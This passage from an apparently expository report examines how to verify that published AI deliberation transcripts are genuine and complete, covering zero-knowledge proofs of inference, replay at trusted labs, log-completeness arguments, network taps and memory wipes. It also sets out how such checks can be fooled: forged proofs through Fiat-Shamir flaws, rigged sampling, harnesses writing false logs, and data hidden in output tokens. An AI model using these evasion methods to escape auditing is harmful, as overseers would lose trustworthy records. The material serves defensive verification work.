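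The results are weak evidence, however. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that on smaller models, the test usually detected compression only about 5 percent of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It also found that differences in software could make two unmodified copies of a model look different. Even a reliable test would apply only to a group of transcripts, so it could not show whether transcript 40,000 is genuine. If the operator is also the developer, it could serve the same biased model through the API as it used for the deliberation.

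A better option is for the operator to keep the weights private and let a trusted site replay the transcripts. Rinberg and colleagues propose an isolated server, separate from the machines that serve customers, which re-runs a sample of a company's traffic to look for stolen weights. A national laboratory could run a similar server for a deliberation. The operator would publish the hash of the weights before the first session and give the laboratory a copy of the weights. The laboratory would check that the copy matches the hash, replay the transcripts that the beacon selects, and sign a verdict on each one.

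If each verdict is only "pass" or "fail", a full replay of the record would release just 131 kilobytes from the site, so the verdicts could reveal almost nothing about the weights. The operator might still worry that the laboratory's staff would steal the laboratory's copy of the weights. Attesting hardware could make theft harder, although the staff could mount the same physical attacks on it as a dishonest operator could on its own servers. Cryptographic proofs of inference are meant to let outsiders check the result without giving anyone the weights.

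The public would also have to trust the laboratory. Three or four sites would be better than one, including one run by opponents of legal rights for AI systems and one in a rival country. If an operator rejected every site its critics proposed, the public would have only the operator's word for where the transcripts came from.

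## Cryptographic proofs that a named model produced the text

So far, an operator that keeps its model's weights secret could show where a transcript came from either by asking the public to trust a chip maker's keys or by giving the weights to a laboratory that the public trusts. A proof of inference, which the operator publishes as a file next to the transcript, requires neither. Anyone with an ordinary computer can use it to check that a committed model produced the text from the recorded inputs, without needing the weights or a GPU. Because the proof relies on mathematics and the strength of a hash function, people in rival countries could check it equally well.

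Such a file is usually a zkSNARK, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. "Succinct" means checking the proof takes far less work than running the model. "Non-interactive" means the operator makes the file once and never has to answer questions about it. A proof system is sound if nobody can feasibly make a false statement pass.

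For years, proofs required far too much computation to use with large models. That requirement has fallen quickly, and the method now works on a model with 400 billion parameters, though only for short texts.

### From weights to equations

The operator first commits to the weights using a polynomial commitment. It encodes the weights as a polynomial and publishes a short value that fixes that polynomial. Later it can prove the polynomial's value at any chosen point while keeping the rest secret. With an ordinary hash, the operator would have to reveal every weight before anyone could use the hash to check a calculation.

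It then writes the model's work as equations. Most of that work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Matrix A holds the activations, matrix B holds weights, and the operator has to prove that their product is C. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then the correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Suppose the operator claims 51 instead of 50. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to catch this. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5, multiplies B by them to get (40, 54), and then multiplies A by that result to get (148, 336). Multiplying the claimed C by 2 and 5 should give the same pair, but it gives (148, 341). The check would miss the false entry only if the verifier's second number were 0, which almost never happens if the numbers come from a huge range. For matrices with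 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and this check takes three million.

However, the verifier had to know B, which contains the secret weights.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol removes that need. The top-left entry of C is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Write the first row of A as the formula a(x) = 1 + x, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. Write the first column of B as b(x) = 5 + 2x, which gives 5 and 7. The entry is then the sum of a(x) × b(x) over x = 0 and x = 1, and the check goes like this:

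1. The operator claims that the sum is 19 and sends the formula g(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x², which should equal a(x) × b(x).
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and computes g(10) = 275.
4. The operator states that a(10) = 11 and b(10) = 25, and proves the second value against its commitment. The verifier checks that 11 × 25 = 275.

If the operator claims 20 instead, it needs a different formula, such as 5 + 8x + 2x². This formula adds up to 20 but gives 285 when x is 10. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of x, so a verifier that picks x at random from 2¹²⁸ numbers will almost certainly detect the false claim.

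Each doubling of the number of products in the sum adds one round, so a sum of 1,024 products takes ten. A single sumcheck can cover a randomly weighted sum of all the entries in C. The operator still has to justify the value 11, which came from the activations, so it runs another sumcheck on the previous layer. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the model's input, which the verifier can read in the record. Cryptographers call this method GKR, after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

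The protocol needs exact arithmetic. Ordinary models round their results, so provers usually work with a version of the model that uses whole numbers.

### Lookup tables, hashed challenges and hidden weights

Some steps in a model, such as replacing every negative number with zero, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these steps, the operator uses a public table that lists the correct output for each possible input, and proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

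Suppose that the table has rows numbered 3, 7 and 9, and that the operator used row 3 twice and row 7 once. The verifier picks a random number z and checks that

1/(z − 3) + 1/(z − 3) + 1/(z − 7) = 2/(z − 3) + 1/(z − 7).

The left side comes from the committed computation, and the right side from the table and the operator's count of how often it used each row. If the operator had used a made-up row 8, the left side would include 1/(z − 8), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal, except by a rare accident.

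In all of these checks, the verifier picks a random number after the operator has committed itself. A public record can't rely on this, because its readers may arrive years later and can't each question the operator. The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces the verifier's number with a hash of everything the operator has sent so far, so if the operator changes its formula to suit the number, the number changes too.

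The order of the steps is essential. If the operator knew in advance that the number in step 3 would be 10, it could claim that the sum is 38 and send 15 + 6x + 2x². This formula adds up to 38 and gives 275 when x is 10, so the false claim would pass every check.

Finally, the operator mixes random numbers into its formulas so that values such as b(10) = 25 reveal nothing about the weights. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a tool called VEIL that adds this kind of hiding, known as zero knowledge, to one family of proof systems and increases the prover's work by only about 3 percent.

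### From GPT-2 to a model with 400 billion parameters

zkLLM, a 2024 system, took around 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved an inference of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. They reported speed-ups of nearly 279 and 185 times over two earlier systems.

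These results covered less than a whole transcript. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that zkGPT offered a partial implementation for a single token and that zkLLM concentrated on particular components. Its own system proves every token of a response. It handled about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and a verifier needed at most 3.7 seconds to check the result. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. At 86 tokens a minute, proving transcript 40,000 would take nearly two hours.

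Anthropic then announced FlashProve on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Its researchers built FlashProve with colleagues at several institutions, including MIT and the Swiss university EPFL, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds at its usual speed.

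Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the main figures:

| Measure | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
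| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |

Maverick consists of many smaller expert networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The prover's work therefore grows with the about 17 billion parameters in use at a time, instead of with the full 400 billion. The prover also keeps the weights in the server's ordinary memory and feeds them to the GPU in pieces, so one GPU is enough. It starts after the model has finished writing and handles many requests together. With 24 requests in a batch, it proved 111 tokens a second, compared with 17 for a single request.

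The comparison with ordinary inference slightly overstates the overhead, because the baseline in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is the time the model needs to read a text in a single pass, which is quicker than writing it token by token. Even so, a factor of 72 is a large improvement on the 1,000 or more that *Towards Verifiable AI* describes as typical of such proofs.

### What it would cost to prove the record

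The cost depends on how many tokens of output each proof checks. FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens has to hold both the inputs and the reply. The published speed also counts the whole window, since 24 windows of 1,024 tokens in about 221 seconds comes to 111 tokens a second. If inputs fill half of each window, the operator must still prove all 1,024 tokens to check at most 512 tokens of output.

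Transcript 40,000 has 10,000 tokens, so it wouldn't fit. The operator would have to produce it in 20 pieces and let the model see at most 512 tokens of earlier text each time. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the costs are roughly these:

| | Transcript 40,000 | All 1,048,576 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 20 | 20.5 million |
| Time on one H100 | 3 minutes | 6 years |
| Price | 15 cents | $159,000 |
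| Size of the proofs | 376 megabytes | 385 terabytes |
| Checking time on one thread | 7 minutes | 14 years |

A thousand GPUs could generate proofs for the whole record in a little over two days, and an organization that can run a million AI sessions could afford the $159,000. Storage is a bigger problem because the proofs take up about 9,000 times as much space as the text. The record would also need a second commitment, since one covers only about 16 million requests, and the operator would have to show that both commitments are to the same weights.

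As with replay, the operator could prove only the most important transcripts and a random sample picked by the beacon. Proofs for a sample of 2,995 transcripts would cost less than $500 and give a 95 percent chance of catching a forger who faked 0.1 percent of the record. The rules should treat a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise, the operator could blame a broken machine whenever the beacon picked a forged transcript.

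A laboratory that had the weights could check the whole record with one pass over the text, which would cost about $2,200 on the benchmark's figures. A proof would cost $157,000 more, but the model's owner would not have to show the weights to anyone, so proofs make most sense for closed models.

The short window is a much bigger obstacle than the price. A model that can see only 512 tokens, or about 380 words, of earlier argument could not weigh a draft constitution properly. Other developers aim to handle longer texts. One firm, Attestable, announced 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with a 16,000-token window that would hold all of transcript 40,000. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that, as of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not repeat the benchmark and Attestable had not said which proof system it used. The public has no reason to accept proofs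 from a system that nobody outside the firm can examine.

FlashProve also covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The operator therefore can't try thousands of seeds and log the transcript it likes best, though it could still try thousands of wordings for the inputs. With greedy decoding, 20 reruns from identical inputs would also produce identical text, so their agreement wouldn't count as evidence. The operator would have to vary the input for each rerun, such as by including a different value from the public beacon.

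### Which model the proof is about

FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of Maverick, but companies normally run a version that uses floating-point arithmetic. Song argues that this is a basic weakness. The two versions' outputs diverge on long texts and wherever two tokens have nearly equal scores, so a company that honestly ran the ordinary model might be unable to prove that the model produced its answer.

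That is a serious problem for a company with millions of customers, but a smaller one for a deliberation. The operator could run the integer version from the first session and name it in the record as the model used. The operator would then have to show that the integer version reasons about as well as the original.

A model converted to whole numbers may not behave like the original. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, converted a small Llama-type model, and their first version produced nonsense because it kept the values passed between layers in only 12 bits. Keeping them in about 24 bits repaired the model, which then chose the same token as the original at roughly 85 percent of 334,705 positions. At that rate, two transcripts from the same inputs would typically diverge within the first ten words. Both might be sensible, but tests of the original model would be an uncertain guide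 to the integer version. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from their conversion, so a careful conversion can work well.

Lim and Yong also warn that a commitment identifies "particular weights, not a marketing name". To link those weights to a known model, its developer could attach proofs with the same commitment to its public service, much as it could with attestation. A university that tested the model for bias through that service would then know that it was testing the model that wrote the record. Constantin lists a similar use for independent evaluators, who currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves.

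Like an attested signature, the proof also has to cover the complete inputs, including hidden instructions.

### Proving random parts of the work

These proofs take so much computation mostly because they cover every step. Several schemes reduce it by having the operator commit to the whole trace, meaning all the intermediate numbers of a run, and then prove only a selection of parts that it couldn't predict. The schemes differ in how much cheating can go undetected.

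Lim and Yong split a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters into 163 chunks. The operator first commits to the numbers at every boundary between chunks. It then proves the first and last chunks, which connect the trace to the input and output, along with a random selection of the other 161 (three in their test). Making the proof took 21 minutes without a GPU, and checking it took 46 seconds.

If one of the 161 chunks is false, a selection of three has a 1.9 percent chance of including it, and a selection of 20 has a 12 percent chance. One false chunk could be enough to rig a transcript. The operator could shift the model's internal numbers at a single layer towards approval of legal rights and compute everything after that honestly. An audit of 160 transcripts, with three chunks proved in each, would have a 95 percent chance of exposing an operator that did this in every transcript, but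 would very probably miss one that did it only in the session that wrote the final summary.

The operator must also have no influence over which chunks are selected for checking. If a hash of the trace determines the selection, as in the Fiat-Shamir transform, the operator can keep altering the trace slightly until the selection misses the false chunks. Lim and Yong measured this on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, so a fraud with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection would take about 12.5 seconds to succeed. They recommend that an outside service record exactly one trace for each session before anyone draws the random challenge. The deliberation's witnesses and beacon could do this, provided that the operator can't register several traces for one session and later choose one that passes.

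*Towards Verifiable AI* checks paths through the network instead of chunks. The operator puts every activation in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the activations and weights that feed into it, then picks one of those activations and repeats the check until the path reaches the input. The researchers first tried checking isolated activations, but two models' activations differed mainly in the late layers, so random checks often missed the difference. A full path always passes through those layers.

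Their method takes milliseconds where full proofs took minutes, and in their experiments it always detected a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. The researchers tried several ways to forge traces and all failed, but they only conjecture that forging one is hard in general. A model with slight extra training on one political question may not differ enough to be detected. The method is not zero-knowledge, so the verifier sees some of the weights along each path. Lim and Yong's prototype doesn't hide the weights either.

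Song's FlashProve-Next tries to use random checks while keeping the weights secret and running the ordinary model, with its rounded arithmetic. The software records the model's intermediate numbers as it runs, and the prover later checks a random sample of the operations and token choices. The checks allow for rounding, so the model does not need an integer version. Song produced such a proof for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters in 450 seconds of GPU time. The argument that this version of the system hides the weights is still incomplete.

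The system's guarantee applies only above a public threshold. At the default setting of one half, Song writes, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still have its proofs accepted. Lower thresholds require more samples:

| Threshold | Samples needed | Relative cost of proving | Tokens of transcript 40,000 outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 | Just under 5,000 |
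| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 | Just under 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 | Just under 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 | Just under 1,000 |

Song chose the default to catch companies that save money, such as by sending customers' questions to a cheaper model. Such a company changes nearly all of the computation, so a high threshold catches it. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has already run the full computation, but the operator of a deliberation might make such changes. Rewriting the final recommendation might take 20 tokens, or 0.2 percent of the transcript. The default setting uses 105 of its 315 samples to check the choice of tokens, and 105 random positions would miss all 20 changed tokens about four times in five.

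Random checks are a sensible way to discourage cheating across a million transcripts, but for the few that decide the outcome, the operator should prove that the named model produced every token.

### False proofs that pass

A full proof is reliable only if the software that checks it is sound. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik found six proof systems that accepted false statements: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. All six computed a Fiat-Shamir challenge without first hashing some of the values that later checks depended on. An attacker could therefore see the challenge first and then solve for values that passed. Similarly, an operator who knew that the random number was 10 could pass off a sum of 19 as 38.

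Sheoran and Wik used the flaw to "prove" false mathematical statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. Developers fixed the six systems between October 2025 and March 2026. All six prove general computations, and none was built for language models, but they rely on the same tools as systems that were, including sumcheck and lookup tables. Sheoran and Wik partly blame academic papers, which often describe a conversation between prover and verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. An operator that discovered such a flaw before others did could attach a passing proof to a deliberation transcript that its own staff had written.

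In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack that works even when the proof software has no bugs. The Fiat-Shamir transform relies on the hash being unrelated to the computation the operator is proving. They designed programs that calculate the same hash internally, use it to predict the challenge, and make a false result pass. They showed that the attack works on GKR-type proofs with any hash function. The malicious program can behave exactly like an innocent one on every input. An ordinary language model has no reason to contain such a calculation, but a dishonest operator might add one if it wrote the equations itself. Verifiers should require a published description of the model's computation, written or at least examined by someone else, with no unexplained steps.

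FlashProve addresses the risk of errors with formal verification. It states the protocol's security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It also includes a fast verifier in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean that is proven to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

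Formal proofs were especially useful because Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and Constantin reports that the team found Claude's choices hard to audit. A reader who distrusts code written by an AI system, perhaps because the deliberation is about the rights of AI systems, can rely on Lean to check the proofs no matter who wrote them.

The protocol exists as a paper, as Lean definitions and as running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match. A person has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express what the public wants to know, because even a perfect proof wouldn't help if, for example, the statement left out part of the model's input. The theorem also can't cover mistakes in the C++ verifier, which most people would use.

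The software that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. The risk falls mainly on the operator, because a faulty prover might leak information about the weights or fail to prove a genuine transcript. The public is less exposed, because a sound verifier rejects false statements no matter how they were produced. It would be sensible for the public to use the fast verifier for routine checks and the Lean verifier for disputed transcripts, and to have critics of the operator read the Lean statements before the first session.

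## Can an unaltered record be shown to be complete?

Even if every transcript has a sound proof, the operator could have run three million sessions and logged only the million it liked. A session it never logged changes neither the log nor its signatures, so every check would still pass. Nobody can show that a record is complete if the operator alone writes it, but a verifier with outside records can compare them with the log to look for missing sessions.

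### The two-worlds argument

Zhao and colleagues turn the skeptics' argument into a short proof. Their auditor returns one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records capture every relevant action and that each action complies, contradicted if the records establish even one violation, and undecidable otherwise. When a claim is undecidable, the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

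Take the earlier claim that the log holds every session the operator ran on the question, with any model, between 1 March and 30 April, and two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions run | 1,048,576 | 3,000,000 |
| Sessions logged | All of them | The same 1,048,576 |
| Log, root and signatures | Identical | Identical |
| The claim | True | False |

The log is identical in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" in World 1, so she must answer "undecidable". Outside witnesses don't change this, because they sign the root of whatever entries the operator submits. The result also holds if the operator can invent sessions as well as hide them, since that makes auditing harder.

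The claim that a log is complete is easier to disprove than to support. One authenticated session missing from the log would disprove it, while supporting it requires independent records that would reveal any missing session. Even disproving it may be hard. If an employee leaked an unlogged transcript, replay could show that the named model produces that text, but anyone with the weights could have run the session. A signature from one of the operator's attested servers would be much better evidence that the operator ran it.

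Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, so they start from records that the company did not write, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace each one into the company's books. The proof does not rule out the same approach for AI sessions, because it applies only if the operator could add a hidden session without changing any independent record. The skeptics' opponents therefore look for ways to make every session leave a trace that the operator can't erase. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027, doesn't specify which records would settle whether a log is complete.

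### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a log passed its own checks despite being false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools and also record what happened. They added a hash chain to the record of a coding harness called aider, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because nobody had altered them after the harness wrote them.

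Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness, which logged all messages to and from the model. They compared the two accounts in both directions. A message that appears only in the ledger is one that the harness left out, and a message that appears only in the harness's record may be one that it invented. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods. They call this their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In harder tests, they changed one item in each of many records and checked the records one at a time:

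| Test | False records detected | Honest records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness writes falsely | 28 of 28 | Not reported |
| Unseen records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 |
| A third company's model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the ledger's record of messages. Exempting such cases reduced the false alarms to one, but Dai and colleagues had written some of the exemptions after reading the records. The last test is more convincing because they could not adjust the rules to fit the results. The comparison was especially good at finding omissions, which matter most for completeness. It detected 43 of 44 in the second test and 29 of 30 in the third.

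AI models that read the records could not replace the ledger. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each of aider's records was a faithful account of the run. One model rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones. An AI system that reads the million transcripts for the public would probably be no better at noticing that one is missing.

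Records can also have gaps when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, although Dai and colleagues had not modified it. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. An honest operator's recording software could leave similar gaps throughout a deliberation, so the operator should test it against an outside ledger before the first session.

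### Numbering sessions and logging attempts

The simplest answer to the skeptics is to number the sessions. If the log holds sessions 1, 2 and 4, verifiers will ask what happened to session 3. Under a stricter rule, the operator logs each attempt, including the inputs, before the model starts, and afterwards logs an outcome, which is either a transcript or a report that the session failed. Once witnesses have signed a root that covers the attempt, the operator can't drop the session undetected because it dislikes the transcript. If the log holds 1,048,600 attempts and 1,048,576 transcripts, the operator must account for the other 24 sessions.

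An operator might blame hardware faults for gaps in the record, but these faults are rare. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use Meta's figures from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, and assume that each GPU in a large cluster writes 2,000 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the whole record takes about 1,460 GPU-hours, so the chance of even one hardware failure is only about 3 percent. Software crashes are probably more common. A verifier with the weights and the seed could replay a failed session and read what the model would have written.

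Numbering and logged attempts can help detect missing records only after a session's first entry has been logged. The operator could run a session privately and log an attempt only if it likes the result. Discarded sessions would never receive a number, so they would leave no gap in the numbering, however many there were.

### Registering the runs beforehand

Medical researchers register trials before starting them so that they can't quietly drop the ones with disappointing results. An operator could do the same by publishing the number of sessions and the inputs for each before the first one begins. Some sessions will summarize earlier ones, so the operator can't know every input in advance, but it can register the rule that determines them, such as "the inputs to session 1,001 are transcripts 1 to 1,000". At the end, anyone can check that every registered session has an outcome.

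Dai and colleagues registered their own predictions. Of the 59 they made for their later experiments, 45 held as written. Readers can be confident that the other 14 did not, because the register fixes the total.

However, registration exposes only registered runs that go missing, so an operator could still hold extra ones in secret. The operator could hold ten deliberations in private, learn which wording of the inputs tends to produce a recommendation for legal rights, and then register an eleventh with that wording and keep a perfect record of it.

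*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured how much a company can gain from private runs on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having people vote on which of two answers is better. An undisclosed policy let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64 percent of the time.

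The researchers also entered several private versions of their own on the real site. Multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the models were identical, because some copies scored higher by luck. A company could gain this advantage without altering any score. Similarly, an operator whose model has no settled view about legal rights could get a favorable deliberation by running the model enough times.

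The public randomness beacon can remove much of this advantage. The operator registers the inputs first, and a later pulse from the beacon determines the seed for each session. If the model is exactly repeatable, each session then has only one possible transcript, which the operator can't know when registering the inputs. The operator could still use secret runs to choose its wording, but not to pick the transcripts it likes. This would take almost no extra work, so any operator that wants people to believe its record should do it. Registration still can't show which questions the operator chose not to ask.

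The operator needs to use a register that the public already watches. Otherwise it could have ten front organizations each register a deliberation in a different place, and publicize only the one that turned out well. A single register for all such deliberations would at least make the other nine easy to find.

### Records kept by someone else

If the operator rents its model from another company, that company has its own record of every session. If those records showed three million deliberation sessions and the operator had logged one million, the difference would contradict the claim that the log is complete. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of all 708 calls to its model in one set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger byte for byte.

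An operator that runs the model itself could let a university manage a gateway, a computer that logs all messages to and from the model. Dai and colleagues enforced a similar arrangement in 84 runs by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was their logging software. No attempt to connect by another route succeeded. The ledger needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records. At that ratio, the ledger for the deliberation would take up about 45 gigabytes.

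Their experiment assumed that whoever ran the test environment was honest, but here the operator would run it. They acknowledge that if nobody else holds a copy, the ledger is only "a consistency check under the operator's control". The university would therefore have to run the gateway on its own machines and regularly publish the log's root.

A gateway also records only what passes through it. The operator might open an account with a second provider, or run a copy of the model on a computer not connected to the gateway. Zhao and colleagues note that supporting a claim may require a gateway that no action can bypass, which is hard to arrange for sessions that can start and finish inside the operator's building.

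### Tapping every cable

The most ambitious answer is to monitor all the data that enters or leaves a data center. Cankaya and colleagues designed a system of this kind for treaties between rival states, in which neither side trusts the other's chips and the operator wants to keep its data secret. An operator could use it for a deliberation as follows:

1. Guards and sensors make sure that data can enter or leave the building only through the monitored cables.
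2. A device on the cables removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites spare fields in each packet (the small unit in which networks send data) with random numbers that the operator's and the verifier's equipment generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
3. The device hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter on the cable gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
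4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data matches the hash and replays the computation that produced it.

If the text of a hidden session left the building, its hash would be on the verifier's list. The operator would then have to explain the hash without revealing that the log omits the session.

As with replay, a few thousand random challenges would probably expose widespread misreporting but miss a single hidden session. Treaties need sampling partly because the traffic is secret, but the transcripts of a deliberation are public. If the data center ran only the deliberation for two months, the operator could publish all its traffic, and anyone could check every hash. A hash that matched none of the published traffic would then be strong evidence that something had been left out.

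Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that a failed check does not by itself show cheating, because a faulty program or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit could also cause it. If a dishonest operator can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection is a much weaker deterrent. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a procedure that attributes each mismatch to either error or malice.

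A more basic problem is that the taps record what leaves the data center, not what runs inside it. The operator could run two million secret sessions and try to smuggle out what it learned. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that when replay allows for rounding, someone who controls a model's output can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Over the record's 10.5 billion tokens, that is 131 megabytes, enough for about 3,300 hidden transcripts. Exact replay could prevent most of this hiding.

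Other channels carry less data. The operator of a cluster with 200,000 GPUs could send out roughly 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. That is too slow for stealing a model's weights, but one bit is enough to reveal that the model usually recommends against legal rights. Cankaya and colleagues concede that trying to block every bit is probably futile, and say that verifiers also need to check how the chips spend their time.

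So far the system is only a design. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they call for specialists to attack it. Until someone has built the device and specialists have attacked it, an operator could not reasonably cite the design as evidence that its record is complete.

### Accounting for the chips' time

If logged sessions account for all of a chip's working time, the chip had no time to run unlogged ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as compute accounting. Verifiers add up the operator's declared work that they have checked, then compare the total with what the chips could have done.

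In the running example, the operator's ability to run hidden sessions depends on its spare computing capacity. At 2,000 tokens a second, and ignoring the time needed to read inputs, one GPU would need 60.7 of the 61 days from 1 March to 30 April to write the whole record. An operator with one such GPU would have almost no time for hidden sessions, but a second would let it write another million transcripts. With 100 GPUs, the operator could run 99 more deliberations of the same size and publish the one it preferred. The operator should therefore let outsiders seal its spare machines while they are switched off, or keep them busy with public work that verifiers can replay.

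The totals will never match exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10²⁵ calculations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some steps to save memory. That problem mainly affects training, but a model's writing speed also varies with text length and the number of sessions in each batch. If verifiers could estimate a chip's capacity only to within 5 percent, even the operator with one GPU would have room for about 52,000 hidden transcripts. Compute accounting can put a rough upper limit on the number of secret sessions, but it can't show that there were none.

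### Wiping the memory

An operator could also load the results of earlier secret sessions onto its machines before 1 March, or store hidden transcripts there until the monitoring ends. Verifiers could guard against both by having the operator erase the machines' memory before and after the deliberation and prove that it has done so. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an engineering firm's first tests of such a method:

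1. The verifier sends the machine a starting value.
2. The machine uses it to compute a long series of numbers that fills its memory. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier ones.
3. The verifier asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows the machine about a millisecond to answer each time.

In Amodo Design's tests, the server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, but recomputing a missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes. The server could therefore answer in time only if it had stored the numbers, which leaves no room for other data. All the memory has to be full at once, because otherwise the operator could move hidden data from one disk to another during the wipe.

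Amodo Design estimates that wiping a system built around Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, but nobody has timed a wipe of the full system. Its engineers filled a single one-terabyte disk in about 1 hour and 35 minutes and scaled the result up to 15 terabytes. They estimate 43 minutes for the same system without its disks, also projected from smaller tests. A day-long wipe would be a minor inconvenience for an operator that needs only two in two months, but a much bigger problem under a treaty that required frequent wipes.

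Some memory has to hold the software that performs the wipe. Amodo Design expects to reduce this memory to less than one gibibyte, which is tiny compared with the weights of a large model but could hold more than 26,000 transcripts. A wipe that works well against secret training would therefore be a weaker safeguard against secret deliberation.

### Machines that nobody has declared

Taps, accounting and wipes apply only to machines that the verifiers know about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their design. Training a powerful model in secret would take a large building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which other states might notice. A deliberation needs far less. At the speed assumed above, 61 GPUs could generate a million transcripts in a day. The operator could rent that many under another name, and they would be too few for any realistic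 inspection to find.

The operator would also need the model's weights on the hidden machines. If the weights existed only inside a monitored data center, secret sessions elsewhere would have to use a different model, which would be less reliable for predicting what the named model would write. Confining the weights this way is impossible if they are public, and hard to verify if the developer has kept backup copies.

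There will therefore almost certainly be no way to determine whether the operator ran any other session anywhere. If the monitoring worked, it could support a narrower claim, for example that the log holds every session that ran in a particular data center between 1 March and 30 April. This would be useful if the operator had also registered the inputs and taken the seeds from the beacon, because it could not then have substituted a rehearsal for one of the published transcripts. It could still have rehearsed elsewhere.

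### Reasoning that the operator leaves out

Even if every session is in the log, an entry may omit part of what the model wrote. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and companies that sell access to them often hide this reasoning or publish only a summary. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden reasoning is often more than ten times as long as the answer. A model might consider a serious objection to legal rights in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer that the public reads.

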